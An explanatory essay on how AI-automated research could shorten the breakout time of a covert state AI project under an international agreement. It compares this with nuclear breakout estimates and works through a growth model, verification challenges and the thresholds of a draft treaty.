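# How AI-Accelerated Research Could Shorten Breakout Time After a Covert Capability Gain

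## Breakout time, detection time and automated AI research

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it is the time a state would need to make the material for a bomb. It matters for AI because several proposals would have rival states limit the development of more powerful AI, and no state will accept such limits for long if a rival could cheat and gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

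Suppose two states agree to cap the size of AI training runs. Before inspectors finish counting chips, one state hides the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and uses them to train a model three times over the cap. This is a small violation in hardware terms. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 in breach of US export controls, roughly a third of the country's total. By that estimate, 10,000 would be about half a percent of what China had.

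But suppose the illicit model is also good at AI research, and its owners use it to develop the next model, which is even better at research. Their lead may then grow faster than 10,000 chips alone could explain. It is hard to say how much faster, or whether the other state would still have time to respond once it found out.

### Where the terms come from

Estimates of nuclear breakout time usually measure how long a state would need to produce 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a significant quantity. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) traces how this estimate changed for Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's uranium stock and its centrifuges, the machines that concentrate uranium, so that producing enough for one bomb would take at least a year. The United States left the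 deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the year after, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week". Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, later wrote that the goal of the one-year minimum was to leave enough time for an international response.

The estimate left out the time needed to turn uranium into a device. US intelligence thought this would take about another year, though Iran could have done much of the work in parallel. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, while the US government had long thought a secret plant more likely.

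The secret route is the one that matters for the two states above. A covert project is a hidden effort, by a state or with its consent, to develop AI beyond what an agreement allows. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats detecting such projects as a separate task from monitoring declared organizations and chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives inspectors two jobs, checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. The second check is needed because even perfect inspection of every declared data center would miss the 10,000 hidden chips.

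Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until other parties have convincing evidence of it, not just suspicion. The IAEA uses the same phrase for the time *available* to detect a step toward a weapon, and it uses that figure to plan how often to inspect. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished weapon parts. The agency's table gives 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for the same uranium inside irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check the materials closest to a bomb most thoroughly and most often. An AI inspectorate would need a similar table for models and chips, and the dispute over automated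 research is largely about what times to put in it.

### The condition an agreement has to meet

An agreement can protect its members from a cheat only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Response time runs from convincing evidence of a violation until a response takes effect. The response could be sanctions, an attack on the data center or a restart of the other side's own AI program. If inspectors need eight months to prove a violation, governments need three more to respond, and breakout takes eighteen, the response takes effect seven months before breakout. If automated research cuts breakout time to nine months, the same response takes effect two months too late.

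Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this condition into an economic model of a pause between two AI powers. Gan defines the response window as the time a secret advance needs to catch up with the frozen leader, minus the delay in carrying out a response. In the model's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months if it waits two years, because its stock of chips keeps growing legally during the pause. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but the direction of the result carries over. Breakout time can shrink while everyone complies, so a margin that looked adequate at the signing may be gone a few years later.

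A short enough breakout time could undo an agreement even if nobody cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about building rules into chips, considers a world in which key states believe that a brief burst of large-scale cheating could bring a decisive advantage before others could respond. Agreements that rely on verification alone would then become unstable. A government that thinks its rival could break out in weeks has a reason to go first, even if it is wrong.

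### What the hidden chips are for

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Proposals tend to cap it because inspectors can count chips and hours more easily than they can measure how capable a model is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), counting a chip that does twice the work of an H100 as two. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts the price of 16 H100e at roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million, which is not much for a large state.

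The forbidden run itself would take up little of the breakout time. An H100 working at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them would finish a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the treaty's cap, in about three and a half days. A hidden cluster of that size is plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody were hiding them, but that with active concealment they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Baker and colleagues design their verification methods around thousands of chips running for multiple months, and a run of a few days falls below that scale. The research program around the run would not, because a project needs months or years to try out methods on small models, discard most of them, and work out which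 ones still help at full size.

The research is worthwhile because chips are only one source of progress. Software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, yields more capability from the same chips. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI. DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues still counted as near the frontier in late 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much. Models trained just under a cap on training compute therefore keep improving, and a cheat with few chips but good methods may get further than expected from its number of chips.

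In automated AI research, AI systems come up with ideas, write code and run experiments to improve AI systems. In each cycle of this work, a researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes code to try it, runs the experiment on a small model and uses the result to decide what to try next. Every so often, the team combines the changes that worked in a full-size training run. AI need not take over all of this at once. Coding will probably go first, and Gan starts the fast phase of the model at that point, with an "automated coder" that does all the machine-learning engineering. Gan assumes that by the end of the phase, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, research on the same chips goes ten times as fast. No one has measured this speedup.

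For a project short of chips, it matters a good deal which jobs the AI can do. A model that only writes code saves the engineers' time, but the experiments still have to wait for the same 10,000 chips, some of which are needed to run the model itself. A model with good judgment about which experiments to run gets more out of each chip. Having no customers gives the covert project one small advantage. In Gan's full-speed case, an ordinary lab puts half its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety, and 45% into serving users. A hidden lab could put nearly all its compute into research, so its share of the world's chips understates its share of the research by up to a factor of two.

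### Why a model is unlike a stockpile

Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work that remains divided by the capacity of the plant. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens it a great deal by reducing the remaining work. Enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The stock does not make the centrifuges any faster, however. A covertly trained model also reduces the remaining work, since it is already part of the way to the forbidden capability. If it can do research, it increases the capacity to do that work too, and the next model increases it again. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on the terms of a short growth equation.

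The contrast is not absolute, because nuclear programs learn too. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had returned to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would have lengthened but stayed under a year, because its engineers had gained experience with more sophisticated centrifuges. Knowledge therefore raised the plant's capacity there too, but engineers gained it only as fast as people learn, while an improvement to an AI model can be used in every copy at once.

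Knowledge is also hard to take back. Under the 2013 interim deal, Iran diluted or converted its 20% enriched uranium, and its breakout time went up again. A training method that works can't be undone in this way. The Arms Control Association makes the same point about bomb design, where restrictions can delay a country's work but can't make it forget what it has learned. A model is also a kind of know-how, and it fits on a few disks, so destroying the hidden chips may leave most of the gain intact.

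Nuclear breakout time is measured to a definite amount, 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, but nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capabilities, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when they choose their thresholds. Two analysts could therefore agree on a covert project's speed and still give different breakout times because one of them thinks the dangerous capability is much further off.

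### Where the views part

Estimates of breakout time for a covert AI project range from months to many years. On the most alarming view, a small violation can become a decisive lead within months. Scher and colleagues expect that once AI systems do the research, a feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years", although they are describing AI development in general, not a hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need many years because it would have so few chips compared with everyone else. The group also wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

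Others doubt that automated research will compound strongly for any project, hidden or not, because experiments need compute and the easy ideas are found first. Gan is not one of them, but an assumption in the model illustrates their concern: quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. This assumption limits explosive growth, but it also means that a project with a quarter of its rival's research compute moves at half the rival's speed, if their AI models are equally good.

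Two of the main questions dividing these views are whether progress speeds up at fixed compute and what the project starts with. A project with 10,000 chips could make a lot of progress if each round of software gains makes the next come sooner, but if each round is harder than the last, it slows down until it gets more chips. A copy of the best existing model and the methods behind it would also give the project a head start roughly comparable to Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 20%, which a project starting from published research would lack.

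Satellites and power meters may not find a cluster of this size, so detection may depend on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A project in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments would need fewer accomplices, so the capability that shortens breakout time could also lengthen detection time.

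## How a covert gain compounds: a worked model

The growth equation for automated research comes from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which the flow of new ideas depends on how many researchers are at work and on how much they have already discovered. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI, where the quantity that grows is software efficiency. Call it A, and set it to 1 on the day a violation starts. A project that reaches A = 2 gets twice as much AI work out of the same chips. The proportional growth rate of A, written g, is then

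g = (research input)^λ × A^(−β),

up to a constant that fixes the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Usually it is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

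The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a given team can achieve by 29%.

This form of equation has fit data outside AI fairly well. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, which many rival models struggle to do. Transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, getting cheaper by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. Automated research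 could raise software efficiency by 100% a year or more, and nobody knows whether the equation holds at that speed.

### When the loop speeds up

While humans do the research, the research input grows only as fast as a company can hire. If AI systems do all of it, the input depends on A. A given set of chips can run twice as many copies of a model that needs half the computing, so

research input = compute × A.

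This step is exact if every software gain reduces the compute needed to run models. If gains instead reduce the compute needed to train models, the project ends up with better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

With compute fixed, substituting into the growth equation gives

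g = g₀ × A^(λ−β),

where g₀ is the growth rate on the first day. As A rises, the project has more researchers, which pushes the growth rate up by A^λ, and harder problems, which push it down by A^β. If λ is larger than β, each gain makes the next one come sooner. The same condition says that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two forces with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first, a single researcher needs two papers to double its own efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory an infinite number of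 them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only in the first does the difficulty grow faster than the workforce.

If research input grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, the point at which the β-drag exactly offsets the extra input. So r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and researchers can estimate it from historical growth rates of efficiency and research input alone. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

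Write δ (delta) for λ − β. The growth equation is then dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1+δ), and integrating it from A = 1 gives

A(t) = (1 − δ × g₀ × t)^(−1/δ).

If δ is positive, the term in brackets shrinks to zero at time 1/(δ × g₀), and A becomes infinite. No real project could do this, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips have limited speed, so the formula must fail before then. If δ is zero, growth is exponential. If δ is negative, the project keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call the case with δ above zero "self-sustaining acceleration" and stress that it can be temporary, because the exponents may change.

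### A project with 1% of the chips

Now take a covert project with compute share s, meaning its compute as a fraction of that of a leading open project, and suppose that it starts with the same models and methods. Its research input is s × A, so its growth rate is

g = g₀ × s^λ × A^(λ−β).

The share s enters only through the factor s^λ, which stays constant as the project advances. The covert project therefore takes s^(−λ) times as long to reach any given level of A as the open one would at full speed. Its smaller share slows progress but does not affect whether progress accelerates, because r does not depend on s. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a parallel result from a different model, in which higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether it is self-reinforcing.

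This example uses λ = 0.3, β = 0.15, g₀ = 3.3 a year and s = 1%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a project like this. Since s is 1%, if the covert project has 10,000 H100e, the open project has a million. The ratio r is 2, so the loop accelerates. With g₀ at 3.3, the open project would start out doubling its software efficiency every two and a half months once its research was fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent software progress that range from 3x a year for pretraining to 10x a year for everything together. Tripling every year corresponds to a growth rate of 1.1, so the example assumes that automated researchers make progress three times as fast as that.

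One percent to the power 0.3 is about 0.25, so the covert project starts at a quarter of the open project's speed with a hundredth of its chips. By the formula, an unrestrained open project would reach a 1,000-fold gain in 1.3 years and the covert one in 5.2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, an early language model. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gain would take more than seven years, compared with a little over five for the covert project.

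The table shows the covert project's software gain after different periods without detection. The right-hand column shows the gain from the same starting speed with the loop switched off, so growth never accelerates.

| Years undetected | Covert lead with the feedback loop (r = 2) | Covert lead with plain exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 6.7 times | 5.2 times |
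| 4 | 98 times | 28 times |
| 6 | 9,300 times | 145 times |

Compounding has little effect at first. After a year the loop has added about 6% to what the project would have had without it, and after two years 28%. By the sixth year the lead is 64 times what plain exponential growth would have given. The covert project's first doubling takes nine and a half months, and its tenth takes less than four. An inspectorate that reliably finds such projects within two years would have to worry mainly about their starting speed and hardly at all about acceleration.

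The late acceleration also makes breakout time less sensitive to the exact threshold of danger. The covert project reaches a 10-fold gain after 2.3 years, 100-fold after 4.0, 1,000-fold after 5.2 and 10,000-fold after 6.0. Two analysts who disagree about whether the forbidden capability needs a 100-fold or a 10,000-fold gain would therefore differ by only two years on breakout time, compared with five and a half years under plain exponential growth.

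The figures in the table show the covert project's lead only if no one else makes progress, as might happen under an agreement that restricts research as well as training runs. If the agreement caps only training runs, and the other side's researchers go on tripling software efficiency every year, the other side would be ahead for about the first three and a half years, until the loop was well under way. After two years, it would have a 9-fold gain, against 6.7-fold for the covert project. If the open researchers also published their methods, the covert project could use them and would be ahead much sooner.

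A covert project can lead in software and still trail in capability. With 1% of the chips, it needs a 100-fold software gain just to run as many AI researchers as the open project could have run on the first day, which takes four years in the example. When Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model, they assume that an AI model's capability depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute. Under that assumption, the covert project has the same deficit to make up in training.

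All the times scale inversely with g₀, which is a guess. Chan and colleagues start their calculation from a software doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly today's pace by one estimate. From that starting rate, the covert project would need 9.3 years to reach its 1,000-fold gain. Eth and Davidson speculate that a project with fully automated research might start with a doubling time of one month, which would cut the time to 2.1 years.

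A weaker loop also makes the covert project take longer. If β is 0.3 instead of 0.15, r is 1 and the project takes 8.3 years. If β is 0.45, r is two-thirds, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the project takes 14.6 years. But in each of these variants the covert project takes four times as long as the open one would, because λ and s have not changed.

### Why wasted effort favors the small project

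With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.45, r is still 2 and g₀ and s are unchanged, but parallel researchers waste much less of each other's effort. The open project would reach a 1,000-fold gain in 0.6 years, about half the time it took before. The covert project would take about 41 years, and after six years undetected its lead would be only 1.4-fold.

A small covert project is at less of a disadvantage when λ is low, because researchers on a large project then duplicate much of each other's work. Suppose a large project has a million AI researchers split into 100 teams of 10,000, and the covert project is the size of one team. If the teams mostly find the same improvements (λ = 0.3), the formula implies that one team working alone achieves 25% of what all 100 achieve together. If the teams nearly always find different improvements (λ = 0.9), one team achieves only 1.6%, little more than its 1% share of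 the headcount.

The next table shows how long a project takes to reach a 1,000-fold gain for different compute shares.

| Compute share | Much duplicated effort (λ = 0.3, β = 0.15) | Little duplicated effort (λ = 0.9, β = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 1% | 5.2 years | 41 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 320 years |

In the left-hand column, ten times as many chips only halve the time. A cheat therefore gains little by hiding more chips, and inspectors would do little to slow the project by finding some of them. Seizing half the hidden chips would slow it by 19%, compared with 46% if little effort were duplicated.

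For a covert project, λ should therefore be considered before r, which gets most of the attention in debates about an intelligence explosion. Both columns have the same r but different values of λ, and the project with 1% of the chips breaks out in five years in one column and takes longer than most agreements last in the other. The evidence on λ is poor. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way, so cutting a project's size slows it more than proportionally. With these values, a covert project with 1% of the compute would start about 630 times slower than the open one. At their 4.5-month doubling time for the leader, the covert project's first doubling would take more than 200 years.

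That figure deserves little weight. The estimates measure research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, and Chan and colleagues note that defining the field too narrowly or too broadly can distort the result. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to chips. At the other extreme, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses values that imply an exponent for labor between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. The note describes its parameters as "basically educated guesses". The λ of 0.3 in the example above falls inside that range, though the comparison needs a caveat about experiments.

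### What the model leaves out

The model counts AI researchers but ignores the chips their experiments need. METR gives labor and compute separate exponents, and its guesses for the two add up to between 0.8 and 1. A covert project with 1% of the compute has 1% of the AI researchers and can run only 1% of the experiments, and both shortages slow it down. If those exponents also hold for a project whose researchers are all AIs, it would start between 40 and 100 times slower than the open project, instead of four times slower. A low λ therefore helps a covert project only if researchers can make progress without many experiments, and whether experiment compute holds back automated research is disputed.

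The worked model also omits training time, which matters because a new AI model cannot help with research until its training is finished. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the example with much duplicated effort, the open project's first doubling of software efficiency takes two and a half months and its tenth takes about one month, so three-month training runs would hold it back from the start. The covert project's doublings take between nine and a half and just under four months, so the same runs would slow it less. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit when research throughput is high.

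The wait may be longer, however, because a small cluster trains more slowly. Ten thousand H100s working at half speed would need roughly four to eight months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That was about the size of the largest runs when Eth and Davidson wrote in early 2025. A project can use some of its software gains to shorten runs. In their example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency allows a run that takes a third of the time and is still effectively ten times larger. They cite an estimate that the need to retrain would make the period from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

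The model also has no ceiling. Software gains on a fixed set of chips must eventually run out, and r has to fall below 1 before they do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to that limit as a parameter, alongside r and the waste from parallel work. Some limits may be close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can improve at most twofold. They also show that if AI speeds up only one of two processes that a training run needs, overall progress spurts and then stalls because of the other. As the table shows, most of the difference the loop makes comes after the first 100-fold gain, so a ceiling at that level would remove most of the danger specific to compounding.

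A small project may run into trouble sooner than a large one, because some methods pay off only at scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives much larger gains when training compute is high than when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. This difference would roughly halve the growth rate of a project confined to small training runs, on top of the s^λ penalty.

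The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research from the first day. In METR's model, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it, so the tasks left to humans limit the speed of research. If AI does 90% of the work, research can go at most ten times faster than before, because humans still have to do the other 10%. The covert project would have fewer of these people than an open one and could not recruit openly. It would also have to hide its power supply, keep its teams apart and do without colleagues elsewhere, and the equation leaves out the resulting delays. Isolation may matter more than it seems, because in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements shared between organizations can make a whole research field accelerate even when none of its members could do so alone. A secret project can still read what others publish, but there may not be much to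 read under an agreement that restricts frontier research.

The model also omits other factors that would help the covert project. If having no customers doubles its effective compute share, the time to a 1,000-fold gain falls from 5.2 years to 4.2 in the example with much duplicated effort, and from 41 years to 22 in the one with little. The model also treats better AI researchers as equivalent to more researchers of the same quality. Chan and colleagues object that even a large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, a gain in quality would be worth more than the equation allows and would not depend on how many copies the project could run.

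The AI Futures Project tries to include this in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) through research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the model's simulations, the last stage of progress, from an AI that matches the best human researcher to superintelligence, ranges from a takeoff of a few months to a stall that only more compute can end. The model has 33 parameters by METR's count, and the AI Futures Project says that only some are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

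## The view that a small violation can become a decisive lead within months

The people who worry most about a fast breakout think r could well be above 1 by the time AI takes over the research. They draw on Eth and Davidson's argument, written for the nonprofit Forethought, that software gains alone could make AI progress faster and faster on a fixed set of chips. They also draw on Scher and colleagues, who argue that limits on chips and training runs become less effective as algorithms improve, and whose draft treaty therefore restricts research too. Both arguments are about AI development in general, and concluding that a hidden cluster could win a decisive lead within months requires several more assumptions.

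### How much research a fixed set of chips can do

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that anyone with enough chips to train a leading model in early 2025 could then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under the usual rule for splitting a training budget between a larger model and more data, 100 times the training compute produces a model only ten times larger, so the chips that trained it can run ten times as many copies.

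Eth and Davidson estimate that a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, after training one of the largest models of early 2025, could have run roughly 100,000 copies of it. But the first models able to do all of AI research may be very slow. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which a model needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, so that ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. At that rate, the cluster's 100,000 copies would do the work of a few dozen people.

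Even that might matter. Davidson says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that there may be only "double digits" of top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations. The comparison holds only if the copies are as good as those researchers, which requires much more than writing working code.

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, a figure between two biased estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of eight months for training language models leaves out improvements made after the main training run. An estimate of 3.6 months, based on the price of running models, also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Davidson has suggested that automated research could improve capabilities a thousandfold in a year, which would take ten doublings.

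### The estimates of r

Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI. For computer vision, Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers that touched on both vision and deep learning.

| Field | Estimate of r | Why it may not carry over to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) | Measures the cost of training models, not of running them |
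| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data training needs, not how much computing |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Logic-puzzle (Boolean satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | Mostly not deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly not deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Infers effort from US programming jobs and computing degrees |
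| Language models | As high as vision, or higher | Preliminary internal analysis at Epoch |

Only chess has a central estimate below 1, though the range for vision extends below 1 too. The averages that Chan and colleagues calculated for three fields of AI research also imply an r of about 1.4. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is the crudest. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's 28% annual improvement on large problems by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of programmers. The evidence is thinnest for language models, which matter most here.

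The mismatch between the compute needed to train models and the compute needed to run them may not be serious. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and the efficiency of running the models doubled every 15.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates in both directions. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, multiply the gains from better training methods and might double r. Counting new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. They arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2. They make this cut because the historical gains came while compute was growing, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep running more and larger experiments. All of these adjustments are judgments, and the final range includes values of r below 1, where the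 feedback loop dies out, as well as values above 1, where it accelerates.

The cut may need to be larger for a covert project. Eth and Davidson suspect that each new scale of hardware gave researchers new easy discoveries, which would stop coming once the hardware stopped growing. A covert project with a small cluster would be working at a scale that the leading labs have already passed, where others have found many of the easy improvements. It could use the published ones, but it would have fewer left to find.

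Eth and Davidson call accelerating progress on constant hardware a software intelligence explosion. They put the chance of one at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware stays constant from the day AI can automate the research and human choices do not prevent the explosion. They were reluctant to give a figure because they did not want readers to anchor on it.

In Eth and Davidson's examples, if the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They think this is roughly as much as leading AI systems now gain in a year from better software, better chips and bigger budgets combined. They warn that anyone planning a pause around the time AI automates research should allow for gains of this size.

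The slow case is more dangerous under an agreement because everyone else has stopped. A violator that managed a 30-fold gain would be about a year ahead at today's pace, even without an intelligence explosion. But this example assumes that the violator starts as fast as a leading project, which is a strong assumption for a hidden one.

### If every new model takes months to train

Eth and Davidson think that waiting for training runs would delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent one. A project could improve its models without retraining them from scratch, through better prompts, better tools and short fine-tuning runs. It could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

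If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they all fit into eight months. Shortening the runs uses up software gains that could have gone into better models, and the remaining gains must be enough to keep r above 1. Eth and Davidson accept that this may be impossible.

Training time would slow a covert project under a low cap less than it slows a leading company. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft treaty, takes about twelve days. Training time would seriously slow the project only if training a good AI researcher takes 10^26 FLOP or more, which would need at least four months on this cluster.

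### What outsiders would see

Inspectors look for chips, buildings, power lines and staff, and software gains add to none of these. The hidden cluster draws about the same power whether it runs the original model or a successor a hundred times more efficient. Most of the physical evidence appears while the project is buying chips and fitting out the building. After that, capability can rise for years with very little new for inspectors to find. Someone who discovers the building late would also learn little from its size about what the model can do.

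Davidson describes a milder version of this problem among companies. He told Transformer that once internal AI systems drive most of the progress, companies might keep their best models private to stay ahead of rivals, and outsiders would have little idea how advanced they were. The researchers interviewed for the article, written around the launch of GPT-5, doubted that companies were hiding much at the time. Secrecy costs companies money because they need to show investors that they are ahead, a pressure that a state project doesn't face.

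Eth and Davidson conclude that rapid software progress would quickly make measures based on computing power out of date for the leading developers. Governments would have to follow the companies' research and test their most powerful internal models. That could work for companies known to be doing the research, but governments can't test models they don't know exist.

Some of the violation might not need hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. Training, as developers do it today, needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could fit a declared data center with slow connections that let it serve users but not train. A model there could still work out better algorithms. The project could test them in training runs under 10^22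 FLOP, which need no approval under the draft treaty, and save the hidden chips for the full-size run.

The draft addresses this in part by making the research itself illegal at any scale. Operators may also have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors may rerun some of the declared work to check it. In notes from August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. They expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement.

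### The thresholds in the draft treaty

The draft bans all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must first hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the computing they will use. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are exempt from these rules. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so those models could not be recalled under a treaty.

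These limits are far below the frontier. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The dangerous scale of training is also unknown, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low, so they chose low limits. They also want a buffer against better algorithms.

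The thresholds also fit the hardware rules. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored, about what a well-funded university lab has. Such a cluster would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A small group could therefore cross the lower threshold without inspectors noticing, but would find it hard to reach the ban.

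Eth and Davidson give a reason to doubt that even a limit of 10^24 operations would stay safe forever. They estimate that a human brain performs about that many between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs in early 2025 used close to a hundred times as many. If the estimate is roughly right, training methods could still improve at least a hundredfold, and a run at the treaty's limit could in principle produce a system as capable as a person. No known method comes close, and the comparison doesn't show how to find one. The estimate also matters for the worked model, which leaves out any ceiling on efficiency. A ceiling only slightly above today's level would stop the loop early, but the estimate suggests there is more room than that.

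### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, so inspectors would have to find clusters a third of the size each year to keep the same assurance.

At that pace, a capability that requires 10,000 H100e when the treaty is signed would require about 14 H100e six years later, which is below the level that inspectors monitor. After ten years it would need only a single home computer, since an H100 has about three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines. Automated research could make this happen much sooner. If efficiency doubled every month, the requirement would fall from 10,000 H100e to 16 in a little over nine months.

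This is the main objection to limiting chips alone, and some people who propose chip limits share it. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were feasible. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the transformer architecture cut the computing needed about sevenfold in one step, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the outset, and they concede that their proposed agreement would not hold up if such an approach succeeded.

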